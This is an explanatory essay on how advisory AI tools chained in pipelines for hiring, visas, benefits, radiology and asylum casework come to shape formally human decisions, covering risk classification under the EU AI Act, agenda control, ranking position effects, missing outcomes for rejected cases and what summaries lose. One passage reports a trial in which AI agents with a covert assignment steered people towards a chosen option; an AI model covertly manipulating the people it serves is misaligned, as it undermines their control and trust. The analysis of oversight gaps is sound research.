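# How advisory AI outputs combine into decisive influence across multi-step pipelines

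## What an advisory AI pipeline is and how its risk is classified

An advisory AI pipeline is a series of AI tools that prepare a decision which a person then formally makes. One tool might screen out cases, another rank the rest, and others summarise the files or suggest an outcome. Employers use such tools to choose staff, and public authorities use them to handle visas and benefits. Laws such as the European Union's AI Act mostly give each tool a risk level based on its task. Those ratings may leave out some of the risk when several tools act on the same case, and it is not obvious how much.

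The following hiring pipeline is invented, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. A company advertises a job and 1,000 people apply. An eligibility filter compares each application with the job's requirements and passes 600. A ranker orders those 600 by how well they match the job description, and the top 100 answer interview questions online. An answer scorer marks the answers and puts 30 people forward. A summariser then writes a short profile of each of the 30, and a recommender names 10 of them. A manager hires 5.

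| Step | Output | Applicants in | Applicants out | What a person may still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility filter | "Meets" or "does not meet" the requirements | 1,000 | 600 | Reopen a rejected application |
| Ranker | An ordered list | 600 | 100 | Read further down the list |
| Answer scorer | A mark for each interview | 100 | 30 | Go through the answers and change the mark |
| Summariser | A short profile | 30 | 30 | Read the full file |
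| Recommender | A list of names | 30 | 10 | Hire someone who is not on it |
| Manager | The decision | 30 profiles, 10 recommended | 5 | |

Each of these tools is formally advisory, because company policy lets staff reopen, reread or overrule anything, and only the manager can offer a job. Of the 995 unsuccessful applicants, the filter removed 400, the ranker 500 and the answer scorer 70, so the manager never saw the names of 970 of them. She could consider the other 25, but she knew them mainly from profiles written by one tool, shown next to a list of names produced by another. Although the manager made every hiring decision, it would be a stretch to say that she rejected all 995 applicants.

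Tools for most of these steps are already on the market. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) lists commercial products that find candidates, match résumés to jobs, predict personality, analyse video interviews and predict how long a new employee will stay. It cites processing speeds of about one résumé per second. *Better Together* (2025) describes experiments on a pipeline in which an AI system interviews applicants, recruiters choose a shortlist, and a hiring manager interviews the shortlisted applicants and passes or fails them.

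Governments have defended such tools by pointing out that a person makes the decision. Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, describes a tool the UK Home Office used between 2015 and 2020 to sort visa applicants into three risk levels, with nationality as one factor. The level determined how closely an officer examined the application. When two campaigning organisations challenged the tool as discriminatory, the Home Office replied that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". That may well have been accurate, but applicants in the top risk level still faced a harder examination than those in the lowest. The Home Office dropped the tool in August 2020, before a court could hear the case. Palmiotto compares this case with the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, where the risk-assessment system did not make the final decision either. Thousands of families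 still went into debt, and the authorities took more than a thousand children from their homes.

### Terms

An *advisory output* is a score, ranking, summary, search result or recommendation that a later decider is formally free to ignore. A *component* is one AI tool or agent that performs one step. The boundary between components depends partly on the observer. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, give the example of a content-moderation service that looks like one component to an outside auditor and several to the engineers who run it. This matters for classification because a vendor could sell the ranker and the answer scorer as one product or as two. A *pipeline* is a sequence of components and people in which later steps use the outputs of earlier ones, ending in a decision about a case. The manager is therefore part of the pipeline.

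*Deference* means following an output, whether or not doing so is justified. A manager defers whether she follows the recommender because she has checked its record over several years or because she is in a hurry. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs, either by following wrong advice or by missing something the tool did not flag. A high rate of agreement between manager and tool is not enough to show automation bias, because the tool may be good or the manager may have reached the same view by herself.

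One can measure a component's influence by replacing its output with a stated alternative, such as a random order for the ranker, then running the later steps again and counting the cases whose outcome changes. The share of cases that change is the component's *individual influence*, and the share that changes when several outputs are replaced together is their *joint influence*. The components have *decisive influence* when their joint influence is so large that the person with the right to decide seldom reaches an outcome that the components' outputs had not already fixed. This definition doesn't depend on the quality of the outputs, so a pipeline that picks excellent staff could still have decisive influence.

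### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. In their example, shareholders have formal control over a board of directors, but top executives may dominate the board and often rubber-stamp what the company's divisions propose.

Their explanation rests on information. In their model a superior and a subordinate must choose among several projects that all look alike until someone investigates. At least one project would be very damaging, so picking blindly is worse than doing nothing. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate learns it with probability *e*. Learning costs both of them effort. A superior who is informed picks her own favourite, which is worth *B* to her. If only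 the subordinate is informed, he proposes his favourite, which is worth α*B* to her on average, where α is a number above 0 and at most 1 that measures how far their interests agree. She accepts, because α*B* is better than nothing and any other choice might be a disaster. Her expected payoff is:

*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × α*B* − the cost of her own effort

The middle term covers the cases where the subordinate has real authority. If a manager has time to investigate one case in ten (*E* = 0.1) and her subordinate always has an informed proposal (*e* = 1), his proposals settle nine cases in ten, although she keeps the right to overrule any of them.

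Rubber-stamping is sensible for this superior, given how little she knows. Telling her to be more sceptical would not help much, because she lacks the information to judge what she is given. More information would help, but Aghion and Tirole list several things that keep a superior from getting or using it, including overload, urgency and the splitting of authority among several superiors. They also observe that outside members of a thesis jury usually have to accept the thesis if they only become involved once the document arrives. A hiring manager who first hears of the candidates when she receives 30 profiles is in a similar position.

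The comparison with AI is imperfect. The subordinate in the model has private interests and works harder when he expects his proposals to stand, but neither need be true of a ranking tool. For such a tool, α would have to measure how closely what it scores, such as resemblance to past hires, matches what the manager wants. The manager is also in a weaker position than the superior. Aghion and Tirole's superior can investigate for herself, whereas the manager in the hiring example gets much of her information from the summariser, one of the tools she is meant to be checking, and has no information about the 970.

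Recent work on AI draws the same distinction. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that a system can acquire real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, even if managers keep the final sign-off. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) makes a similar point about research teams and adds that an approval has substance only if the person can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, request further checks, and genuinely override or escalate the recommendation. The hiring manager can meet these conditions for 30 people if she has a free afternoon, but it is hard to see how she could meet them for 1,000.

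Some experimental evidence suggests that people can sign off on a decision without controlling it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a trial in which each person's AI agent had a covert assignment to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. Measuring the agents' influence requires a baseline, since some people would have chosen the same option anyway. An agent with a covert assignment is also a harsher test than an ordinary recommender.

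### What risk classification is for

A tool's risk class determines which legal duties apply to it. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) explain in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that the Act prohibits systems with unacceptable risk, sets mandatory requirements for high-risk systems and leaves minimal-risk systems to voluntary codes. The provider of a high-risk system must, for example, run a risk management process and reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Meeting these requirements costs money, and Gasiola and colleagues warn that this gives companies a reason to seek a lower class. They also warn that letting companies choose how to measure risk invites "risk hacking".

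The rules for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment, apply from 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The original date was August 2026.

Regulators classify a tool's risk mostly by its task. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a tool's class depends on whether its intended purpose includes one of the listed uses. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) similarly states that an agent's class depends on where people apply it, not on its architecture. This approach is practical because the provider has to classify the tool before selling it, when the provider may not know which other tools a customer will connect to it. A closed list of uses also spares most systems in a field like employment from the heavier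 duties, and it gives a tool the same class in every member state.

Rating by purpose also prevents a company from escaping the high-risk class just by putting a person at the end of the pipeline. The European Commission reasons that human involvement does not change a system's purpose, and it treats human oversight as a legal requirement for high-risk systems. The model of formal and real authority supports this approach, since a person's signature on a decision is weak evidence that they controlled it.

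But a tool's effect depends on more than its task. The same answer scorer could give a recruiter one more factor to consider, or it could cut 100 candidates to 30 without anyone listening to their answers. The legal definition of intended purpose does cover the "specific context and conditions of use", as the European Commission notes, but only as the provider specifies them in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. *Per-component classification* means giving each tool a risk level based on its own task, without assessing what the tools do together. The AI Act comes close to this when it exempts some preparatory tools from the high-risk class, though the Commission's draft would treat certain linked tools as a single system.

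### The claim and its rival

The claim to test is that rating components separately underestimates the risk of the whole. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". They mean agents built on large language models inside one organisation, where one agent's mistake can spread to the others or agents built on similar models can fail on the same inputs. Their statement is weaker than the claim, because it leaves open how often the whole is riskier than the parts and by how much.

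Neumann and Singh give the example of an employee who types "I'm feeling overwhelmed" into a workplace support chatbot. One component retrieves the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, another classifies the case as a mental health crisis, and a third writes a response to a crisis. The company ends up with a formal report, though the employee may only have had a bad afternoon. Each component did roughly what its makers built it to do, so an audit of any one of them could miss the problem.

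Legal scholars had found a version of this in data protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, which assumes that one can tell at which stage the decision is made. Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, argue that this is often unclear in a multi-stage process, and that early automation can foreclose later outcomes despite human input. Mireille Hildebrandt, reviewing the article for Jotwell, thought the most significant problem was that the law focuses on the final decision and ignores how earlier automated steps shape the choices of the person making it.

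The opposing view is that a human decision-maker and repeated checks make a pipeline safer than its parts. Engineers add checks because they catch mistakes, and even Neumann and Singh accept that components can dampen or cancel one another's effects as well as amplify them. *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring* (2026) describes how an invented certificate in an AI-improved résumé can become the premise of later interview questions, and it considers a human checkpoint between stages as the structural remedy. But the reviewer must be able to find out the truth about the candidate, and the paper notes that such checkpoints take up reviewers' time and that researchers have rarely measured how much they help.

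A simple calculation shows why both views can sound right. Suppose each of three screening steps has a 10% chance of misclassifying any applicant, independently of the others. An unsuitable applicant then gets through all three only once in a thousand times (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), compared with one in ten for a single step. But a suitable applicant passes all three only about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so the three steps together lose 27% of suitable applicants, compared with 10% for a single step. The manager can still reject an unsuitable applicant when she reads the profiles, but she never sees the suitable applicants who were screened out.

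These rates also depend on whether the steps make their errors independently. If the three steps always misjudge the same people, unsuitable applicants get through 10% of the time, so the extra checks add nothing. The loss of suitable applicants also falls back to 10%, but the same people now lose at every step.

Lastly, supporters of the rival view can fairly point out that hiring managers also did not consider most applicants in the process the AI pipeline replaced. In the conventional process that *Better Together* describes, recruiters use the application materials and a keyword-based match score to choose whom to shortlist, and the hiring manager meets only those people. It is sensible to compare the invented company's pipeline with those recruiters and their keyword score, since nobody was ever going to read 1,000 applications carefully.

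## Filters and rankers: choosing which cases people see

Nobody is going to read all 1,000 applications carefully, so a filter or ranker picks out the ones that people do read. Both give each case a score, such as an estimate of how well a résumé fits the job description. A filter drops every case below some threshold, while a ranker sorts the cases from the highest score to the lowest. The software then shows the resulting list to a person, often one page at a time, and the person reads part of it and chooses from that part.

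A filter or ranker can keep a person from seeing a case in two ways. *Hard exclusion* means the case is not on the list the person chooses from. *Soft exclusion* means it is on the list, but so far down that the person never reads it. The same case can be hard-excluded for one person and soft-excluded for another. At the invented company, the applicant ranked 101st is soft-excluded for the recruiter, who could scroll down and open the file, but hard-excluded for the manager, who receives only 30 profiles.

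### What later steps can't recover

Suppose that 40 of the 600 applicants who reach the ranker are the ones the manager would want most if she knew everything about all 600. The ranker places 28 of them in its top 100, which is quite good, since a random draw of 100 applicants would contain only about 7. But the answer scorer, the summariser, the recommender and the manager all work from those 100. Even if the answer scorer made no mistakes and the manager spent a week on the profiles, the company could find at most 28 of the 40, and any further filter could only lower that number. Someone would have to return to the ranker's full list to find the other 12, and nothing in the later steps gives anyone a reason to do so.

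How much this matters depends on the kind of decision. The company has five jobs to fill, so 28 strong applicants are plenty. It may well hire five excellent people, in which case only the other 12 lose out. But a benefits office should pay everyone who qualifies, and a hospital should treat everyone with a tumour, so finding only 28 of 40 cancer patients would be a bad result.

Soft exclusion can be just as complete as hard exclusion. In the second *Better Together* experiment, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 25,536 applicants for a junior software job to a pipeline that began with an AI interview of 30 to 40 minutes. About three quarters never completed it. Recruiters still received those 19,133 applications and could have chosen any of them for the 35 places on the shortlist, but they ignored applicants who had not completed the interview. These applicants were not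 obviously weak. Their résumé scores averaged only 1.4 points lower, on a 100-point scale, than those of people who finished. The employer probably gained from using the AI pipeline. Shortlisted candidates from that pipeline passed a final interview 20 percentage points more often than those from the conventional one, although this estimate is rather uncertain (standard error 11.8 points).

### Agenda control

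The idea that whoever picks the options can control what a free chooser ends up with is much older than AI. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models a public body that proposes a budget to voters, who can only accept or reject it. This body, called the agenda setter, wants to spend as much as possible. If the voters reject its proposal, spending reverts to a level set by law.

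Suppose a voter's ideal budget is $100 million and she dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If the fallback is $60 million, she will accept anything up to $140 million, which is as far from her ideal as the fallback is. If the fallback is zero, she will accept $200 million. If the fallback is already $100 million, she will reject any increase. More generally, Romer and Rosenthal prove that in majority votes, as long as the fallback is below what the median voter wants, lowering it never reduces the budget that voters approve and may raise it.

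The voters in this model are fully informed, and nobody rushes or deceives them, but they still end up with a budget they would never have picked because nobody else can put an alternative on the ballot. Agenda control is therefore a separate problem from automation bias. A manager who judged every profile perfectly and distrusted every AI tool would still be choosing from 30 people. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) gives a stronger result for a setter who can make several proposals in a row. Under a certain condition on voters' preferences, this setter gets its favourite outcome whatever the initial fallback.

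A ranking tool is not an agenda setter in this full sense, because it doesn't work out the worst list the manager would accept. The theory's predictions about exploitation therefore apply only if the people who sell or configure the tool have aims of their own. Its account of fallbacks applies better. If the manager dislikes all 30 candidates, she can leave the jobs empty or ask a recruiter to go back to the 600. The more trouble these options are, the weaker the candidates she will accept.

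An easy second way to find cases should then reduce the list's influence. Recruiters at Jobindex, a Danish job portal, see a list of AI-recommended candidates for each job, but they can also search a database of more than 180,000 CVs themselves. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) compared the gender balance of candidates across 58,765 jobs. The AI list alone was less fair than the recruiters' own searches, and the fairest results came from recruiters who looked at the AI list first and then searched for themselves. Recruiters decided for each job whether to use the recommendations, so the jobs in the two groups may have differed in other ways. The study also didn't measure how many strong candidates both methods missed. Recruiters viewed about 106 CVs per job on average, so their own keywords and filters also left out nearly the whole database, and a second method probably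 helps mainly because it leaves out different people.

### Position effects

The effect of soft exclusion depends on how much an item's position changes what people choose. To measure this, researchers have to change the order of the items and compare people's choices. Click counts alone are not enough, because a good ranker puts better items at the top, and people would have preferred many of them anyway.

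Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, changed the order of Google results while tracking students' eye movements. Some students saw the normal results, some saw the top two swapped, and some saw the whole page in reverse order. Students looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked the first far more. In the swapped condition, when judges considered the second result more relevant, students who clicked only one of the two still chose the first 10 times and the second 7 times. Students did partly adjust to a bad ranking, as the average position of a clicked result moved from 2.66 in the normal order to 4.03 in the reversed order. The experiment was small, with usable eye data from only 16 students in this phase. A later eye-tracking study, *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, found that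 users' trust in Google's ranking had weakened.

Much larger numbers come from the travel site Expedia, which showed some customers hotels in random order in 2012 and 2013. *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* (Greminger, 2022) analysed 51,510 of these searches, which averaged 26 hotels each. Moving a hotel from the middle of the list to the top raised its chance of a click by 1.8 percentage points, about 40% of the average click rate. Its chance of a booking rose by about 38% of the average booking rate. Attractive hotels gained more from a high position than unattractive ones. If the same holds for applicants, a low position harms strong applicants most, because weak ones would rarely be picked in any position.

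The two sets of results conflict on why position matters. Ursu's *The Power of Rankings* (2018), which also uses the Expedia experiment, found that position affected which hotels people inspected but not whether they bought a hotel once they had inspected it. That suggests the problem is attention, and that requiring staff to open every file would mostly solve it. But the Google students favoured the top result even over one they had looked at, and opening every file would not fix that. Warning people may not fix it either. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* describes an experiment in which search results favoured one election candidate. The 8.6% of participants who noticed the bias shifted even further towards that candidate, on average, than those who didn't, though people who notice bias may differ in other ways.

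In a pipeline, the next reader may be a language model. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on a mock shopping website that showed eight products in two rows, in random order. All three favoured the top row, but they favoured different columns. The paper's estimates imply that Claude Sonnet 4 was about 3.4 times as likely to choose a product in the top row as an identical one directly below it. The ratio was 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Telling the models to ignore position made no significant difference, and strong position effects remained when they received a plain data list instead of a web page.

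Other experiments found much weaker effects. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), models recommended the fifth hotel on a list only 3.7 percentage points less often than the first, on average. Most models hardly responded to position, but one favoured the first hotel by about 26 points. Models' preference for early options seems to grow with the length of the list. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found this pattern in lists of up to 160 options, even when the researchers reversed the numbering to rule out a preference for small numbers.

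*CITECHOICE* (2026) shows how misleading unshuffled results can be. In its records of AI search agents, the share of documents that agents cited fell by 42 percentage points between the first and fifth positions. When the researchers replayed searches with a document moved above its competitor, the share rose by only about 8 points, and in a separate set of 56 pairs it did not change at all. Most of the 42-point drop therefore can't safely be attributed to position. Models differ so much that the average across studies is of little use to a company deciding whether to connect a ranker to another AI component. Even a measurement of one model may become outdated when the model is updated. Allouah and colleagues found that an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its preference from the bottom row to the top.

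### When ranking only orders the work

Sometimes a ranker only decides what people read first, because they read everything in the end. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this on 93,326 X-rays at five NHS trusts in England. On randomly chosen days, an AI tool moved suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue. The median time to a radiology report fell from 47 to 34 hours. The median time to a CT scan was 53 days with or without the tool, and the time to a lung cancer diagnosis did not change significantly. Staff reported practically every X-ray in both groups, and saving about half a day at the start made little difference when patients waited weeks for the next step.

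Even when people read every case, ranking can cause harm by delaying some of them. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, cites a hospital where an AI tool cut the median time to detect bleeding in the brain from 512 minutes to 19. If such a tool wrongly put patients at the back of the queue, they could be worse off even though a radiologist would eventually look at their scans. Ranking can also affect decisions if it changes how people read a case, as with the Home Office tool whose risk levels determined how closely officers examined each visa application.

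The more common problem is that people run out of time. A recruiter who has five hours and spends three minutes on each application will read the top 100 of the 600. If 1,200 applications arrive for the next job, the same five hours cover the top 8% instead of the top 17%. The ranker has become a filter, and nobody chose its threshold, which depends on how much time the recruiter has.

When cases keep arriving, the lowest-ranked ones may wait forever. For example, a benefits office might receive 120 claims a week, have time to read 100, and always take the highest scores first. After a year, about 1,000 claims would be waiting, none of them officially rejected. Most would have low scores, because newer claims with higher scores keep going ahead of them. The ranker largely determines whose claims are in this backlog, although no reading order could clear it.

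A quota has a similar effect even when someone reads every case, because only a limited number can succeed. *Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Karim and Tan, 2026) tested five language models as gatekeepers, each playing a professor who receives requests for paywalled articles, unpublished datasets or a CV. In a pilot with one request at a time, every model approved every request, wherever the requester came from. The models then had to choose between a requester from a richer "Global North" country and one from the "Global South", and they showed clear preferences. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly chose the person from the South, while two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3n E2B, mostly chose the person from the North.

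Order mattered here too. Llama chose the first-listed person 95% of the time when that person was from the North and 55% of the time when that person was from the South. Order also affected larger models. Claude's median rate of choosing the Southern requester rose from 73.5% to 92.3% when that requester was listed first. The scenarios are artificial, since a professor can email the same article to two people. But the pilot shows how a test in which every case can succeed could miss a preference that affects who is chosen when places are limited.

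### Missing outcomes for rejected cases

A company may not be able to tell from its hiring results that a ranker is bad. If four of the five people it hires do well, its records show an 80% success rate, and that rate could be the same whether the ranker missed none of the 40 strongest applicants or 30 of them. The company has no record of how the 12 who fell below the cut would have done, because they never worked there.

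Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem, where a "label" is the recorded outcome of a case. When a judge refuses bail, nobody learns whether the defendant would have returned to court. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes a medical version that researchers have studied since at least 1983, in which only patients whom doctors select get the definitive test, so estimates of another test's accuracy can be wrong for everyone else. In lending, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that testing a credit model on approved applicants misrepresents how accurate and fair it is for all applicants.

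The missing outcomes can also preserve the error. Jobindex trained its recommender only on responses from candidates whom recruiters had contacted. If the tool undervalued some group and recruiters rarely found members of that group by other means, the data would contain little to correct the error.

Some checks don't need outcomes. The company knows who all 600 applicants were, so it can compare how often men and women reached the top 100. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that this kind of comparison doesn't require knowing how anyone would have performed, whereas a measure based only on the outcomes of accepted people misses disparities among the rejected. But equal selection rates would not reveal the 12 missed applicants, because six might be men and six women.

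Lenders often estimate the missing outcomes through "reject inference", which *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes. They might assume that rejected applicants would have repaid about as often as accepted applicants with similar records. This is reasonable unless the two groups differ in ways the records don't show. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) proposes using the differences between decision-makers, since one loan officer might accept an applicant whom another would reject. But a single ranker that screens everyone removes much of this variation.

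Researchers can also follow rejected people elsewhere. Aka and colleagues checked the LinkedIn profiles of 3,641 applicants after five months and found that 16% of those who had not completed the AI interview reported a new job, compared with 22% of those who had. The researchers took this difference mainly as a sign of how actively people were looking for work. It is weak evidence of how well any of them would have done the job they applied for.

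### Auditing rejected cases

The most direct check is to take a random sample of the cases a tool rejected and have someone examine them as if they had passed. The reviewer shouldn't know the tool's scores, which could influence the review. Because the sample is random, the company can use it to estimate how many good cases it is losing overall.

Checking the applicants the ranker left out takes a fair amount of work. It left out 500, 12 of them among the strongest. If a recruiter reads 50 of the 500 at 15 minutes each, the audit takes 12.5 hours and has a 28% chance of finding none of the 12. Reading 100 takes 25 hours and reduces that chance to about 7%. If the recruiter then finds two strong applicants, the best guess is that there are 10 among the 500, but the true number could plausibly be anything from 2 to a little over 30. An employer who hires often could pool small samples from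 many jobs, if the ranker and the kind of job stay much the same.

Looking only where mistakes are most likely takes less work. The hiring prototype in *Humble AI in the real-world* (2025) shows recruiters a second table of candidates whose rank is especially uncertain, and lets them choose how many to see. This should reveal some candidates who narrowly missed the cut. It would not help a strong applicant whom the tool had confidently placed near the bottom, and it can't provide an estimate for the whole rejected group.

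Reading rejected applicants' files also gives only an estimate of how they would have performed. To find out, the company would have to hire some of them, which few employers would do for an audit. Checking outcomes is easier in medicine, because a missed illness often becomes apparent later.

In the lung cancer trial, checking disagreements between the AI tool and the radiology report took a lot of work and still missed some cancers. The two disagreed on 28,261 X-rays, 30% of the total. Experts reviewed 26,505 of these, after the researchers capped the less serious categories at 1,000 reviews each. They found nothing to act on in 21,511 and referred 672 for suspected lung cancer. They did not review the X-rays on which the tool and the radiologist agreed. Of the 558 patients who turned out to have lung cancer, 33 had X-rays that both had classed as normal. Those patients waited a median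 of 177 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both had classed the X-ray as abnormal. A random audit of 1,000 of the roughly 65,000 X-rays without a disagreement would have had only about a 40% chance of including any of those 33.

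## Summaries and search assistants: choosing what people know about a case

In the hiring example, 30 candidates are left when the summariser runs. It largely determines what the manager knows about them, though it doesn't remove any.

Suppose a candidate's file records nine years running a hospital's payroll, a two-year gap in which she looked after her father, and a reference that calls her "careful, if sometimes slow". The summariser could leave out the reason for the gap (*omission*). It could open with the gap and put the hospital in the last line (*emphasis*). It could turn the reference into "struggles with deadlines", which changes the tone (*framing*). Or it could credit her with an accounting qualification she never claimed (what researchers call a *hallucination*). The manager could discover any of these by opening the file. She will probably ask for the certificate if the qualification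 matters to her, but nothing in the summary would prompt her to ask about the candidate's father.

A *search assistant* raises the same problems for a whole collection of documents. It finds passages that seem relevant to the user's question and writes an answer from them. Because it ranks passages as well as summarising them, the user may not see one that it ranked too low, just as a recruiter may not see an applicant ranked below the cutoff.

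### What a summary loses

Information theory has a general result about this, the *data processing inequality*. Let X be the thing the manager wants to know, such as why the candidate was away from work. Let Y be the full file and S the summary. The summariser sees only the file, so the summary can depend on X only through Y. The *mutual information* I(X; Y) measures, in bits, how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. The inequality is:

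I(X; S) ≤ I(X; Y)

In words, a summary can't contain more information about the case than the file it came from. The proof takes two steps. One can count the information in the file and the summary together in either order, which gives:

I(X; S) + I(X; Y | S) = I(X; Y) + I(X; S | Y)

The last term is what the summary adds for someone who already has the file, which is zero. The second term is what the file adds for someone who has only the summary. This second term is the exact size of the loss, and since it can't be negative, the inequality follows.

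Suppose candidates with a two-year gap were either caring for a relative or in prison for fraud, with equal probability, and the file always gives the reason. The file provides one bit of information about the reason. A profile that says only "two-year gap" provides none, so the manager has to treat both kinds of candidate alike, however intelligent she is. If the profile gives a reason but gets it wrong one time in ten, it provides only about 0.53 bits. Nearly half the information is lost because the manager can't tell which profiles are wrong. Another AI tool couldn't recover the lost information from the profiles unless it could also read the files.

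A summary can leave out important facts because the summariser has to select them before anyone knows what the decider will want to ask. Even a five-word summary could preserve everything the decider needs if the decision depends on a single fact.

The inequality also compares what is available to the reader, not what she takes in. A tired manager who skims 30 full files may learn less than she would from 30 good profiles, so summaries can improve decisions even though they always discard something. A search assistant can add information by finding documents that nobody would otherwise have read. The inequality still holds as long as Y includes those documents as well as the file.

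### How control of information moves a rational reader

Lost information makes decisions less accurate on average, but it needn't push them in any particular direction. Someone who controls what the decider learns can push decisions quite hard. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) describe a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor can design the investigation however he likes, but he has to report the result truthfully, and the judge knows the design.

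Take 100 defendants. With no investigation the judge acquits all of them, since each is probably innocent. With a perfect investigation she convicts 30. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and also for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. When the judge hears that the evidence points to guilt, the odds are exactly even:

0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.5

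She therefore convicts 60 people, although everyone in the courtroom knows that only 30 are guilty. The judge reasons correctly and could not do better with the reports she has. She decides 70 cases correctly (30 convictions and 40 acquittals), the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without an investigation.

A recruitment agency that writes candidates' profiles and earns a fee for each hire would be in a similar position to the prosecutor. An AI summariser may not be, because it may have no aim. The 60 convictions are the most any investigation could produce here, and there is no reason to expect a tool's accidental errors to fall in the pattern that produces them. A careless summariser would also make some guilty people look innocent. As with a ranker, the people who sell or configure the tool can still give it an aim, for instance if a vendor instructs the model to present candidates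 positively.

The model may underestimate how much AI summaries can sway readers, because it assumes the judge knows exactly how the prosecutor's investigation works and can discount its results. If she wrongly believed the investigation was perfect, the prosecutor could get 100 convictions with one that always pointed to guilt. People who read AI summaries seldom know how often the tool makes each kind of mistake, so they may trust the summaries more than the judge trusts the prosecutor.

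### Experiments on AI summaries

In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) measured how language models change a text when they summarise it and how readers respond. On average across the models they tested, the summary had a different tone from the original in 26.42% of cases and favoured the early part of the text in 10.12%.

An earlier version, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), explains the measurements. The researchers took 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon electronics reviews. A language model labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the researchers counted how often the two labels differed. To measure emphasis, they split each original into thirds and checked whether the summary was clearly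 more similar to the first third than to the middle third.

Most of the changes in tone were mild. In the four models of the earlier version, the most common change for reviews was from positive to neutral, which may just mean that the summary left out the customer's enthusiasm. Depending on the model, between 1.6% and 4% of review summaries reversed the tone completely, from negative to positive or vice versa.

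UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports the result that drew the most attention. Researchers asked 70 people to read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. Participants said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and 52% after reading the original. The university describes this as customers being 32% more likely to buy, but the gap is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of about 62%. The researchers also deliberately picked examples where the summary drastically changed the review's sentiment, such as from negative to positive. The experiment therefore shows that a reversed summary can change a decision, but not that the average AI summary raises sales by nearly as much.

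The models were GPT-3.5-turbo and five open models with at most 27 billion parameters, all far weaker than the best models of 2026. The error rates may be out of date, but people's response to a misleading summary probably isn't, because it depends on the text and not on which model wrote it. Abeer Alessa told Live Science, in *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, that a change of framing could also affect how people see a patient or a school applicant. That is plausible, but an official deciding on someone's claim has a file to go back to and a duty to read it, unlike a shopper who intends to buy a headlamp.

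### The UK asylum tools

The Home Office, the British interior ministry, uses two AI tools to support caseworkers who make that kind of decision. To decide whether someone is a refugee, a caseworker first considers the person's own account, including what they fear and why, and then whether that fear is well founded, given conditions in the country they left. For the first step, Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) summarises the transcript of the applicant's interview. For the second, Asylum Policy Search (APS) answers typed questions by finding and summarising the Home Office's notes on individual countries.

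There is good reason to want such tools, because transcripts can run to 50 pages or more and 62,171 cases were waiting for an initial decision at the end of September 2025. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports on small pilots of both tools in 2024.

| | ACS (interview summaries) | APS (country policy search) |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | May–June and September–October 2024 | October–December 2024 |
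| Caseworkers with the tool / without it | 60 / 15, then 45 / 15 | 50 / 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool / without it | 334 / 95 | 270 / 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Available to all caseworkers | April 2026 | July 2025 |

Assessors also examined a sample of decisions from each group and upheld a similar proportion with and without the tools. None of the problems they found in the ACS cases were reported as related to the tool. The Home Office concluded that neither tool appeared to affect the quality of decisions.

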